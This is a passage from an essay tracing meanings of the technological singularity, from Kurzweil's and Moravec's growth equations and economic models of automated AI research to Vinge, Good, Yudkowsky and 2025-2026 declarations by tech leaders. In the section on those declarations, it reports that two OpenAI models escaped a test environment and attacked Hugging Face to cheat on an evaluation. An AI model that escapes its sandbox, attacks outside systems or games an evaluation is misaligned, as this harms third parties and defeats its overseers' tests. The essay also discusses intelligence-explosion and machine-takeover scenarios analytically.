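Kurzweil's later figures fit the double exponential less well. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling about every 16 months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. The formula he fitted in 2001 implies an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he described the record since 1939 as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means plain exponential growth. The amount of computing added each year has therefore kept increasing, but the percentage growth in his recent data has not.

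Kurzweil expects machines to match people by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045, and ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported in September 2026 that he still held to these dates. His definition of the singularity has become more specific. In 2001 he described it as change so rapid that it ruptures human history. In the 2024 book it is the point at which people merge with artificial intelligence by connecting their brains to virtual neurons in the cloud. In this version, acceleration causes the singularity, and the singularity itself is a change in people. When Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) asked about such a merger, he called thinking machines a way for humans to expand who they are and predicted that this would continue exponentially.

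### Moravec's variant, which reaches infinity

In February 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec told Kurzweil by email that the first assumption, V = c₁W, was too pessimistic because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. One might be an algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation, and another a circuit that fits twice as many gates into the same space. Ten such innovations make a computer 1,024 times as powerful, but under Kurzweil's assumption they would add only ten equal steps.

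Moravec therefore tried V = eᵂ, so that each unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor. If knowledge still accumulates in proportion to computing power, W′ = cV, then V′ = VW′ = cV². This equation gives hyperbolic growth, so V and W both become infinite at the same finite date. Knowledge is still small shortly before then, however. If V starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 50, W is only 3.9 in year 49.

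Kurzweil and Moravec agreed that this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. They then looked for the weakest assumption that still leads to infinity. The table, which omits constants, combines their results with two borderline cases that Sandberg reports from Moravec's work.

| Speed at which knowledge W grows | Result |
|---|---|
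| W | Exponential |
| W(1 + log W) | Double exponential, finite at every date |
| W(1 + (log W)²) | Infinite at a finite date |
| W² | Infinite at a finite date |
| eᵂ | Infinite at a finite date |

The boundary lies between the second row and the third. Growth reaches infinity whenever the exponent on the logarithm is greater than 1. An exponent of 0.9 keeps growth finite forever, while 1.1 gives a date on which the equation fails, yet no data about real inventions could distinguish the two values. More and Kurzweil called very fast growth that never becomes infinite a "surge" and a true mathematical singularity a "wall". Kurzweil admitted that the difference between the two outcomes came from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

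Kurzweil chose a surge over infinite growth, mostly because he couldn't imagine an infinite amount of knowledge. Sandberg found a weakness in how Kurzweil's equations avoid infinity. They assume that spending on computing, N, grows at a steady rate independent of knowledge, W. But better technology makes the economy richer, which allows more spending on computers. If N depends on W even slightly, growth becomes hyperbolic. Kurzweil himself got W′ = W² + 1 when he let resources grow in proportion to knowledge and added a constant amount of human work. The solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2.

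Kurzweil later offered a reason for the milder curve. He argued that the Internet's value to each user grows only as the logarithm of the number of users. With n users, its total value is then proportional to n log n, which corresponds to the double exponential in the table. This is a plausible guess about networks, but it doesn't explain why spending on computing should be independent of what people learn from it.

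### Why an exponential has no date of its own

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in 2006 that acceleration could never identify a particular moment as the singularity, because an exponential curve has no special point. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, he concluded that someone drawing Kurzweil's graph in 1800 would have placed the singularity in 1800, and that people a thousand years from now will still think it is approaching.

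Kelly supported this with one of Kurzweil's own charts, which shows major events in the history of life and technology arriving at ever shorter intervals. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its straight line to the present, which implied that the singularity was already happening. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, rightly called the extension "utterly invalid". The time axis runs through 10 years ago, 1 year ago and a tenth of a year ago without ever reaching today, so a straight line on it approaches an interval of zero at whatever date the chart-maker counts back from. For the same reason, nobody can use the chart to argue that the singularity is near.

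Kurzweil conceded the main point, agreeing that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". But he argued that the same doubling can have very different consequences at different levels. When the Arpanet, a forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the Internet later grew from 10 million to 80 million in the same number of years, it changed the world.

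This defence works, but it defines the singularity by something other than the shape of the curve. A rising curve passes any given level only once, so there can be a definite date when a computer matches a brain. However, that level comes from facts about brains, and the slope of the curve is not special on that date. We can use Kurzweil's law to work out when technology will reach a threshold, but someone has to choose the threshold first. In early 2026 a reader told Kelly that real phase transitions are changes in how things are organised and don't depend on how fast anything is growing. Kelly agreed, admitted he had confused the two, and thought such a transition could come "any day now".

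Kelly's objection also fails for hyperbolic growth. The percentage growth rate rises along a hyperbola, so an observer can use it to tell points on the curve apart and calculate how much time is left before the curve reaches infinity. For X′ = aX², the time left is 1 divided by the growth rate, or 50 years at 2 percent annual growth and 10 years at 10 percent. If anything in the real world grows this way, its acceleration can be used to date a singularity.

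In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that exponential growth is ordinary. A bank account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years. Computing stands out only because it grows faster, at about 60 percent a year. A literal singularity would require doubling times that shrink to zero. Felten knew of no theory that predicted this, and he knew of "virtually nothing" that grew faster than exponentially.

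Kurzweil could accept the first half of this, since he has always denied that growth rates become infinite. The second half is too strong. In a comment under Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that world population growth had risen from about 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent. He did not expect growth rates to rise forever, but asked whether they could reach 10 or 100 percent a year before the limits of technology stopped them. He thought most people would call that a singularity, even though nothing would become infinite. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, found faster than exponential growth in all six of the information-technology trends they tested, and took this as a sign that the pattern would eventually have to change.

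### The economists' version

Economists have theories of the kind Felten was missing. They often describe how technology, A, grows with the general equation from Sandberg's overview, A′ = gAᵠ. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for new knowledge. A positive φ means that old discoveries help people make new ones, while a negative φ means that people have already made the easy discoveries, so each new one takes more effort than the last. The table shows three histories that start at A = 1 with growth of 2 percent a year.

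| φ | Level in year 50 | Level in year 90 | Growth rate in year 90 | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 1.1% | Percentage growth keeps falling |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 2% | Percentage growth stays the same |
| 1.5 | 4 | 100 | 20% | Infinite in year 100 |

Growth "slows" in the first row only in percentage terms. The amount added each year is proportional to the square root of A, so it keeps rising forever. For any φ above zero, a peak in yearly additions like the FAQ's requires something more, such as a ceiling.

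Sandberg remarks that economists have tended to choose equations that rule out explosive growth because they regard infinite knowledge as absurd. Kurzweil chose the surge for a similar reason. This is not an argument against using an explosive-growth equation for the decades before it reaches infinity.

Kremer's population model is the best-known case of φ above 1, and it gets there from modest assumptions. It needs three of them, where L is population:

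1. Output is Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of workers less than doubles output, for instance because there is only so much land.
2. Population always rises until output per person falls to the level needed for survival. Y/L is therefore constant, which makes L proportional to A^((1−α)/α). Better technology means more people, not richer people.
3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and inventions build on existing technology, so A′ = BLA.

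The third assumption would give exponential growth if population stayed the same, but the second makes population depend on technology. Combining the two makes A′ proportional to A^(1/α). The exponent 1/α is greater than 1 for every permitted value of α, so growth is always hyperbolic. For population, this gives L′ = [B(1−α)/α]L². If α is ½ and population initially grows by 0.1 percent a year, the formula makes population infinite after 1,000 years.

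The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who study the effects of artificial intelligence on growth, distinguish two kinds of explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite within a finite time. Kurzweil's double exponential is of the first kind, and Kremer's and Moravec's hyperbolas are of the second.

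Falling birth rates have since made Kremer's second assumption false. But if machines can do research, a richer society can use its gains to build or copy more researchers without needing more births.

### Growth when machines do the research

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already modelled this in 1985. In his model, people spend money at a constant rate on machines that do computer science as well as humans, and the price of computing falls faster when there are more computer scientists, human or machine. If the computing power a dollar buys initially doubles every four years, the number of computer scientists becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a hundredth of the budget, this still takes only about 21 years. But the model assumes each discovery is as easy to make as the last.

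The newer models drop that assumption, so whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the equation

A′ = A^(1−β)E^λ,

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The larger β is, the harder new ideas are to find as software improves. The larger λ is, the more an extra researcher adds. Suppose that every improvement makes AI systems cheaper to run. Software that is twice as good then lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), and it rises if λ is greater than β. This is the economists' condition again, because φ is now 1 + λ − β.

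The paper's example sets λ − β at 0.39. The growth rate then becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings of software quality, when the software is roughly 370 times as good. If quality initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year, reaching that point takes about three years and four months. The example ignores shortages of computing power and data, either of which could stop the process early. Automated researchers need computing power to run their experiments as well as to run themselves.

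*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the condition for acceleration in terms of returns to research. Progress accelerates if doubling the total research ever done more than doubles the supply of automated research labour. With a return of 1.2, for example, each doubling of research multiplies the supply by 2.3, so the next doubling takes less time. With a return of 0.8, it multiplies the supply by only 1.7, and progress slows. The paper also finds that the kind of progress matters. Reducing the compute each system needs has the same role as population growth in Kremer's model, because the same chips can then run more systems. If research only makes systems more capable, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and acceleration cannot last.

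Another condition is that machines can do all of the essential work. Aghion, Jones and Jones stressed this for the economy as a whole, and *Efficiency vs Capability* applies it to AI research. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and machines can do 90 days of the work but humans must do the other 10. Making the machines a thousand times faster cuts the project to just over 10 days, and making them a million times faster saves almost no more time. Progress can be at most ten times as fast until someone automates the remaining work.

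Kurzweil and More had disagreed about this in 2002. More expected different parts of technology and society to advance at different speeds, "with the slower holding back the faster". Electricity and the telephone took decades to change how people worked, and companies often bought powerful software without reorganising themselves to use it. Kurzweil thought progress would go around the slow parts, as a stream flows around stones. He pointed out that people who still plough with oxen have not held back chip-makers.

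Both can be right, depending on whether the slow activity is a necessary step. Chip-makers do not need oxen, but they do need factories, and Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. How far an acceleration in AI research would spread also depends on which slow steps are necessary. Software could improve a hundredfold while clinical trials still hold back medicine, and a definition of the singularity that refers to technology as a whole has to count both.

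*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) adds the bottleneck of selecting and checking good ideas once machines generate them automatically. People or machines must do this work, and there is more of it as ideas multiply. Growth accelerates without limit if ideas increase faster than the work of sorting them, but not if that work increases faster. The model also allows for energy shortages, in which case growth is limited by physical resources rather than by thinking.

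These models make a serious case for acceleration, since their main condition is simple and nobody has shown that it fails, but they do not establish that the condition is met. A difference of 0.39 between two hard-to-measure quantities separates an explosion from steady growth, and the equations leave out most of the bottlenecks.

### When the chain becomes an S-curve

Kurzweil's chain of S-curves can rise without limit only if new technologies keep adding enough. Suppose one technology replaces another at regular intervals. If each doubles the ceiling of the one before, the envelope is exponential. If the gains shrink to 100 percent, 50 percent, 33 percent, 25 percent and so on, the ceiling rises to 2, 3, 4 and 5 times its first value, and keeps rising without limit in a straight line. If the gains halve each time, to 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 percent, the ceiling never exceeds 4.8 times its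 first value. In general, the chain has a final ceiling exactly when the percentage gains add up to a finite total. A chain that grew exponentially before its gains began to shrink this fast is itself an S-curve, with an inflection point.

The rate of progress can also peak without an overall ceiling. If each new technology doubles the previous one's ceiling but takes three times as long to arrive, the average amount added each year falls by a third with each step. The envelope still rises forever, but it rises fastest at the beginning.

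In a chain of innovations that grows faster than exponentially, each innovation has to come sooner than the last. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which wealth and invention grow more than in proportion to population. Each period of growth ends in collapse unless an innovation lifts the city's resource limits, and the time available to find one shrinks as the city grows, until it is too short. If output rises as the 1.2 power of size, a city ten times as large has only 63 percent as much time to produce its next major innovation.

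*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a possible course for AI progress. Growth is exponential at first, at a speed set by human researchers, and becomes faster than exponential as machines take over the research. It then settles into a second exponential at machine speed, because no system can design, build and test its successor in less than some minimum time. Finally, it levels off at an absolute limit. Suppose the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Without a minimum time, infinitely many generations would fit into ten years. But if no generation can take less than a month, the shortening stops after 24 generations, a little over nine years in, and each generation after that takes a month.

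This history contains both the acceleration and the peak. Percentage growth reaches its maximum when the machine-speed exponential begins, while yearly additions reach their maximum only as that phase ends. The time between the two maximums depends on how far away the absolute limit is.

Kurzweil accepts a final limit of this kind. In 2001 he thought that the capacity of matter and energy to support intelligence would become an issue "within a couple of centuries", and in 2024 he thought that we were still "very, very far" from that limit. His view is therefore compatible with the inflection-point definition, but he applies the term "singularity" to a much earlier part of the same curve. If the pace of progress doubles every decade, it will be about 21 times the 2001 pace in 2045, when Kurzweil expects his singularity. If the doubling continued for two centuries before the limit took hold,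 progress at the inflection point would be about a million times as fast as in 2001.

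## The singularity as a limit to prediction or the arrival of superintelligence

Kurzweil's curve gives a date for the singularity only after someone has chosen a threshold for it to cross. Vernor Vinge had chosen the creation of minds more intelligent than any human as the threshold eight years before Kurzweil published his law. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 that people would have the means to create such minds within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended".

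### Vinge's four steps

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of that talk, reasoned as follows:

1. Technology will produce greater-than-human intelligence. Researchers might build a superhuman computer, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.
2. The new minds will drive progress themselves, much faster than people can. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can try out plans in their heads, which solves many problems thousands of times faster. Machines could run such trials faster still.
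3. Progress will include the making of even more intelligent minds, in less and less time.
4. At that point "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but three of the four depend on better computer hardware. If each route independently had a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 percent. If the three hardware routes all succeeded or all failed together, that chance would be only 51 percent.

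Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through a year in 32 seconds. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. He doubted that a thousand years of living would give a dog's mind any human insight, however fast it ran.

The second and third steps might need only weak superintelligence, since a million years of ordinary thinking done in one year could produce very fast progress. The fourth step needs strong superintelligence, because if the new minds think as we do, only faster, we can still guess roughly what they will want and try.

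### Good's intelligence explosion

The third step comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

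"Unquestionably" is too strong. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine is better than people at designing machines, but it might not be able to design one better than itself. Even if it could, the improvement might be too small for the next machine to do the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who had argued about the singularity on the Extropians' list, made the condition more exact by comparing the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. To sustain it, each improvement in intelligence has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 0.9, the process dies out after a total of ten improvements, including the first. At 0.99, the total is 100. At 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round after the first improvement brings about 117 new ones.

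Hanson gave reasons in 1998 to expect a low number. Designers make the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder as they get better at it. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without rising any faster, and computers had made engineers far more productive without speeding up Moore's law. This is good evidence about a loop that runs through human brains, which engineers could not redesign, but weaker evidence about a loop in which the designer improves itself. Yudkowsky still treated the question as an open problem in a later paper on the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment". Economists address nearly the same question when they compare λ with β in their models of automated research.

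### Two ideas under one name

In September 1998, in the middle of the Extropians' debate, Vinge reduced his position to two points. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress. The second, which concerns what people today can know, was that once it exists, progress will take forms that are "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson, who had hoped to examine a precise theory, gave up and wrote that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

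Neither point involves infinity. Vinge told Broderick, McCluskey, and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that he did not use the word "singularity" to mean anything infinite. He told Broderick that he had borrowed it from general relativity as a term for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

Prediction can fail without any superhuman mind. Transpolitica quotes Maxwell's example of "the little spore which blights all the potatoes". Superhuman minds could also leave much of life predictable. Michael Nielsen compared such minds to humans, who live among bacteria but have never come to dominate them. Machines might occupy some niche that people don't care about, leaving people as predictable or unpredictable as before in the rest of life.

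Nick Bostrom counted three claims in Vinge's idea:

- **Verticality**: technological progress becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: someone creates minds that far exceed human ones.
- **Unpredictability**: people before the event cannot know what will come after it.

Bostrom then asked what we should say if Verticality and Superintelligence turned out to be true but Unpredictability turned out to be false. We could say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. He thought this was a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

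Vinge's writings imply that the singularity is the arrival of superhuman minds, and that very rapid progress and the failure of prediction are consequences he expected. In 1993 he called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, and he later replied to Bostrom that Verticality, or very rapid progress, was a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. On this reading, the arrival of a superintelligence whose behaviour we could predict would still count as the singularity. Sandberg (2009) argued that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once minds can be copied like software.

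Bostrom did not think there would be a singularity if engineers learned to build things atom by atom but had no superintelligence. Progress would be very fast by today's standards, but people would still take years to design complex machines. Under the FAQ's definition, however, this would be the singularity if it were the fastest progress in history, regardless of who did the designing.

### Three schools

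By 2007 Yudkowsky thought that discussions of the singularity had split into three schools. Each has a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change is faster now than in the past | Change follows smooth curves, so people can forecast when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
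| Event Horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future different in kind | Only a mind at least as intelligent could know what a superhuman one will do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The loop runs away at the speed of transistors and creates superintelligence before it reaches physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

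The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's Moore's law to 2099 is predicting what happens after superhuman minds appear, which is impossible under the strong Event Horizon claim. The same forecast assumes that progress will continue at a human pace. If researchers a thousand times faster than people took over, and nothing else slowed them down, a doubling that takes two years would take about 17.5 hours. The strong Event Horizon claim also conflicts with the third strong claim, a rapid ascent to the physical limits, because that too is a prediction about what happens after superhuman minds appear.

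Yudkowsky places Vinge in one school, but the second and third steps of Vinge's 1993 essay belong to another, the Intelligence Explosion. This may be why many readers treat the three ideas as one.

Yudkowsky considered the inflection-point definition but refused to call it a school. He asked what makes the time of fastest progress interesting "apart from its definition", and what follows from it. His complaint that it lacks separate premises and conclusions is partly unfair, because Eder and McCluskey did argue that a feedback loop and physical limits would cause the rate of progress to peak. But they drew no conclusion from the peak. Vinge's superintelligence would have consequences even if progress never slowed down. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim also implies a slowdown, since the growth of intelligence eventually reaches physical limits, but for Yudkowsky everything important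 happens before then.

### How much a goldfish can know

Vinge suggested that posthumans would be to us as we are to goldfish, which are "permanently clueless" about our world. Hanson objected that minds do not fall on a single scale where each level is incomprehensible to the one below. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have language and general reasoning, so someone can explain to us, at least in outline, how a very different mind works. Groups also understand things that no single member does. Hanson expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stop at a definite point.

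Hal Finney added that even insects can predict human behavior fairly well. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid. It knows nothing of collecting or gardening, but its crude model is accurate enough to save its life. People might make similarly crude but useful predictions about posthumans.

Yudkowsky used the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate how some prediction remains possible. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But a weak player who could not predict any of its moves could still predict that it would win. If you know what a superior mind is trying to achieve, you may be able to predict something about the outcome even if you don't understand its methods.

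Bostrom based his case on the values of superintelligences. He argued that people can influence these values because they will create the first superintelligences or become them. The superintelligences will then use their great technological power to shape the world to suit those values. Bostrom imagined a small number of "tracks", each leading to the world that contains the most of whatever its rulers value. To forecast the far future, we would need to know which values the builders will hold. He also expected superintelligences to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, whatever they valued.

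This argument is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that the builders will give the machine the values they intended, and Bostrom admitted that a serious mistake could prevent this. Even if the machine has the right values, people might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter best satisfies those values, or to imagine living in it. Bostrom's practical argument is better. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about over another, but hardly anyone who worries about superintelligence believes that.

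Nielsen thought the dispute treated prediction as all or nothing. An event is somewhat predictable whenever we have reason to consider some outcomes more likely than others, as people did before the American election of 1996. Physics and mathematics also rule some things out. If signals cannot travel faster than light, a superintelligence cannot make them do so, and computer scientists have proved that certain problems cannot be solved efficiently.

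Vinge partly conceded the point, admitting that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He noticed that critics had once doubted mainly that machines could equal people, whereas Hanson's contributors most often criticised his claim of unknowability. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed" view increasingly plausible, in which a superhuman mind might have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, supported by a vast unconscious organisation that gave it extraordinarily good intuition. He continued to defend a mild version of his claim, in which progress after superintelligence is different in kind and less knowable than before. In his notes for a later talk, Vinge (2005) again wrote "less knowable/predictable".

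The concession changes the definition, because if predictions lose accuracy gradually instead of failing all at once, the singularity can be placed at a particular time only if someone decides how much accuracy counts as useful.

### Why the horizon moves

People measure the limit to prediction from their own date, so it moves forward with time. For someone who can see thirty years ahead, the horizon was 2023 when Vinge gave his talk in 1993, and it is 2056 today. Eder and McCluskey made this objection in the FAQ, and Chislenko preferred the phrase "Concept Horizon" because it refers to an observer and has an "ever-elusive position".

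Whether anyone can reach the horizon depends on how technology grows. Suppose people can foresee the world only until technology reaches ten times its present level. The table gives the year in which their horizon lies for the same three example curves as before.

| Observer's year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 45 | 24 |
| 10 | 33 | 46 | 36 |
| 20 | 43 | 47 | 54 |
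| 40 | 63 | 49 | No horizon |

On the exponential curve, the prediction horizon is always 23 years away. On the hyperbolic curve, it approaches year 50, so observers at different dates increasingly agree on when it will occur. On the logistic curve, it disappears in year 24, when technology passes a tenth of its ceiling and can no longer grow tenfold. Progress on that curve is fastest 22 years later, at the inflection point, when people can foresee all the remaining growth. Under these assumptions, the prediction horizon and the inflection point cannot be the same event.

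Vinge's limit to prediction seems fixed in time because he tied it to a one-time event, the creation of a superhuman mind, which would have at least a rough date. The failure of prediction is a claim about that event's effects and has no date of its own.

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He still forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, so he did not mean that prediction had failed. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. Altman described superintelligence as close, so he did not mean that it had arrived either. AI was helping researchers build better AI, which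 he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and progress would "keep accelerating" along "one smooth curve". This is Kurzweil's singularity, and it is open to Kelly's objection that a smooth exponential has no point at which a takeoff starts.

Nobody outside a black hole's event horizon can see in, and nobody who has crossed it can come back. Vinge used the first property, and Elon Musk used the second in January 2026, when he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and described it, in a podcast reported by LaPresse (2026), as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". Altman's phrase also fits the second property. But nobody can observe that events have become irreversible, so this claim is harder to test than one about intelligence or speed.

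Elon Musk has applied the word "singularity" to many things. In February he used it for a website where AI agents talk to one another, according to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026). In November he wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and welcomed readers to the singularity, citing safer Tesla driving software, according to a Ticker News item that srmanuel reposted on a forum (*Welcome to the Singularity*, 2026). Electrek (2026) noted that Musk had predicted human-level AI for 2025 and moved the date to 2026 when it did not arrive.

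Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area, has been more careful. In May 2026 he said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and he told Semafor that he took "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in". According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he still expected AGI around 2030, saw only "soft self-improvement" so far, and had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments prepare. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that he predicted at Stanford that people would recognise the foothills ten years from now, and that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster (which would make the average rate of change a hundred times higher).

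Altman went further in July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" in a podcast quoted in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He added that for the first time in over a decade he was thinking about what comes after superintelligent AI. Days before, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. By December, eighteen months after saying that humanity was past the event horizon, Altman was describing the singularity as still to come. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we are on the eve of the singularity".

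The December interview comes closest to Vinge's meaning. Altman said that people have no strong intuition about what models much smarter than themselves will do. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he wanted governments to limit how far AI outstrips people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He did not think the limit had to be permanent, because people would get smarter too. On this view, policy can delay the point at which prediction fails. Vinge had argued in 1993 that every advance brings such an advantage that a ban merely ensures someone else gets there first. This is presumably why Altman wants the same limits to apply to all laboratories.

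Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, made the only declaration with an exact date. In August 2026 they told investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st", while admitting that the term was "fuzzy". Kahn reports that they had figures showing that sign-ups had risen 50 percent in a year and that incorporations through Stripe's service for new companies had more than doubled. These figures show that businesses were suddenly being founded faster, but they could equally reflect an ordinary boom.

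In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun this year. Citing Vinge, he defined it as the time when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep pace. In mathematics, for example, people may need months or years to work through OpenAI's proofs. But people who have fallen behind can still predict some of what comes next, as mathematicians who haven't yet read the proofs can predict that more will come.

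Some critics reject all these claims. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that Altman's essay never defines the term. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, tested the July claim against a definition they took from Vinge, which requires machines to exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. They found that AI meets neither condition. A model's internal settings are fixed when training ends, so the models that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack, and people still start every round of improvement. They also denied that human and machine intelligence lie on one scale.

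The fixed settings prove little, because Good's machine designs its successors and could do that without altering itself. The point about people is stronger. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that humans still chose research goals and checked results, so the loop still depended on people. The missing scale does not matter to Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, however anyone ranks those activities. Success in mathematics alone does not meet that definition.

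Vinge anticipated this kind of argument in 2005. He wrote that in a "soft takeoff" the transition takes years, and people may dispute when it begins and ends. In a "hard takeoff" it might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, so eighteen months of announcements can only be part of a soft takeoff.

| Declaration | Closest meaning of "singularity" | Is it an inflection point? |
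|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Accelerating change through self-improving technology | No, he expected progress to keep accelerating |
| Musk, January 2026 | Accelerating change that nobody can reverse | No, he described AI as growing exponentially |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | An era of change leading to AGI | Not yet, the steeper part lies ahead |
| Altman, July 2026 | Arrival of superintelligence | He made no claim about a peak |
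| The Collisons, August 2026 | Accelerating change in business | No, their figures show a rise and no slowdown |
| Clark, October 2026 | Science too fast for people to follow | No, AI is still speeding science up |
| Musk, November 2026 | Arrival of superintelligence | He made no claim about a peak |
| Altman, December 2026 | Superintelligence, with a prediction horizon | No, the great changes are still to come |

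None of these would count under the FAQ's definition, and most are evidence that the inflection point has not been reached. If technology as a whole is still accelerating, as most of these speakers believe, that point is still ahead. Someone announcing it would have to say that progress has never been faster but has stopped accelerating, and would probably need years of slower progress to be sure.

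## The singularity as the transition to posthumanity

None of the executives who announced the singularity in 2025 and 2026 reported any change in human beings, which many transhumanists consider central to the singularity. According to Sandberg's Transhuman Page, transhumanists have "no clear definition" of the term, but it usually means both unimaginably fast change and humanity becoming posthumanity.

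Rapid change and the transition to posthumanity could each happen without the other. People might take ten thousand years to become posthuman, through improvements so small that nobody lived through unimaginable change. Or factories and laboratories might transform the world in a decade without changing human bodies or minds. Neither history would contain a singularity in the usual sense, which requires both. The FAQ's definition, which Sandberg set beside this one, requires neither. He did not choose between the two definitions on that page, or explain whether fast change is supposed to produce posthumans or the reverse.

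### More's three definitions

Max More worked out the posthuman version in the 2002 exchange published as More and Kurzweil. He thought Vinge had left the meaning of the word open, so he offered three definitions:

1. The singularity is a prediction horizon, either fixed at a date, often about 2035, or moving forward with the observer.
2. The singularity is a takeover by artificial intelligence, which More also named after Moravec. Superintelligent machines follow immediately after human-level ones and leave people behind. In the happier versions, the machines raise people to their own level by uploading them.
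3. The singularity is a "surge into a transhuman and posthuman era". Technology keeps accelerating and transforms the human condition quickly but without a sudden break. The rate of change "need not remotely approach infinity".

Only the surge requires people to change. A machine takeover could leave every human being exactly as before, merely overtaken.

Max More expected the surge. He favoured two of Vinge's routes to superintelligence, computer networks and close links between people and machines, with biologists improving human intelligence in the early stages. He granted that a single runaway machine was possible, but he didn't expect a singularity in which humans "play no part" once a self-improving machine exists. He expected biology to become a vestigial part of our nature and evolution to stop depending on our genes.

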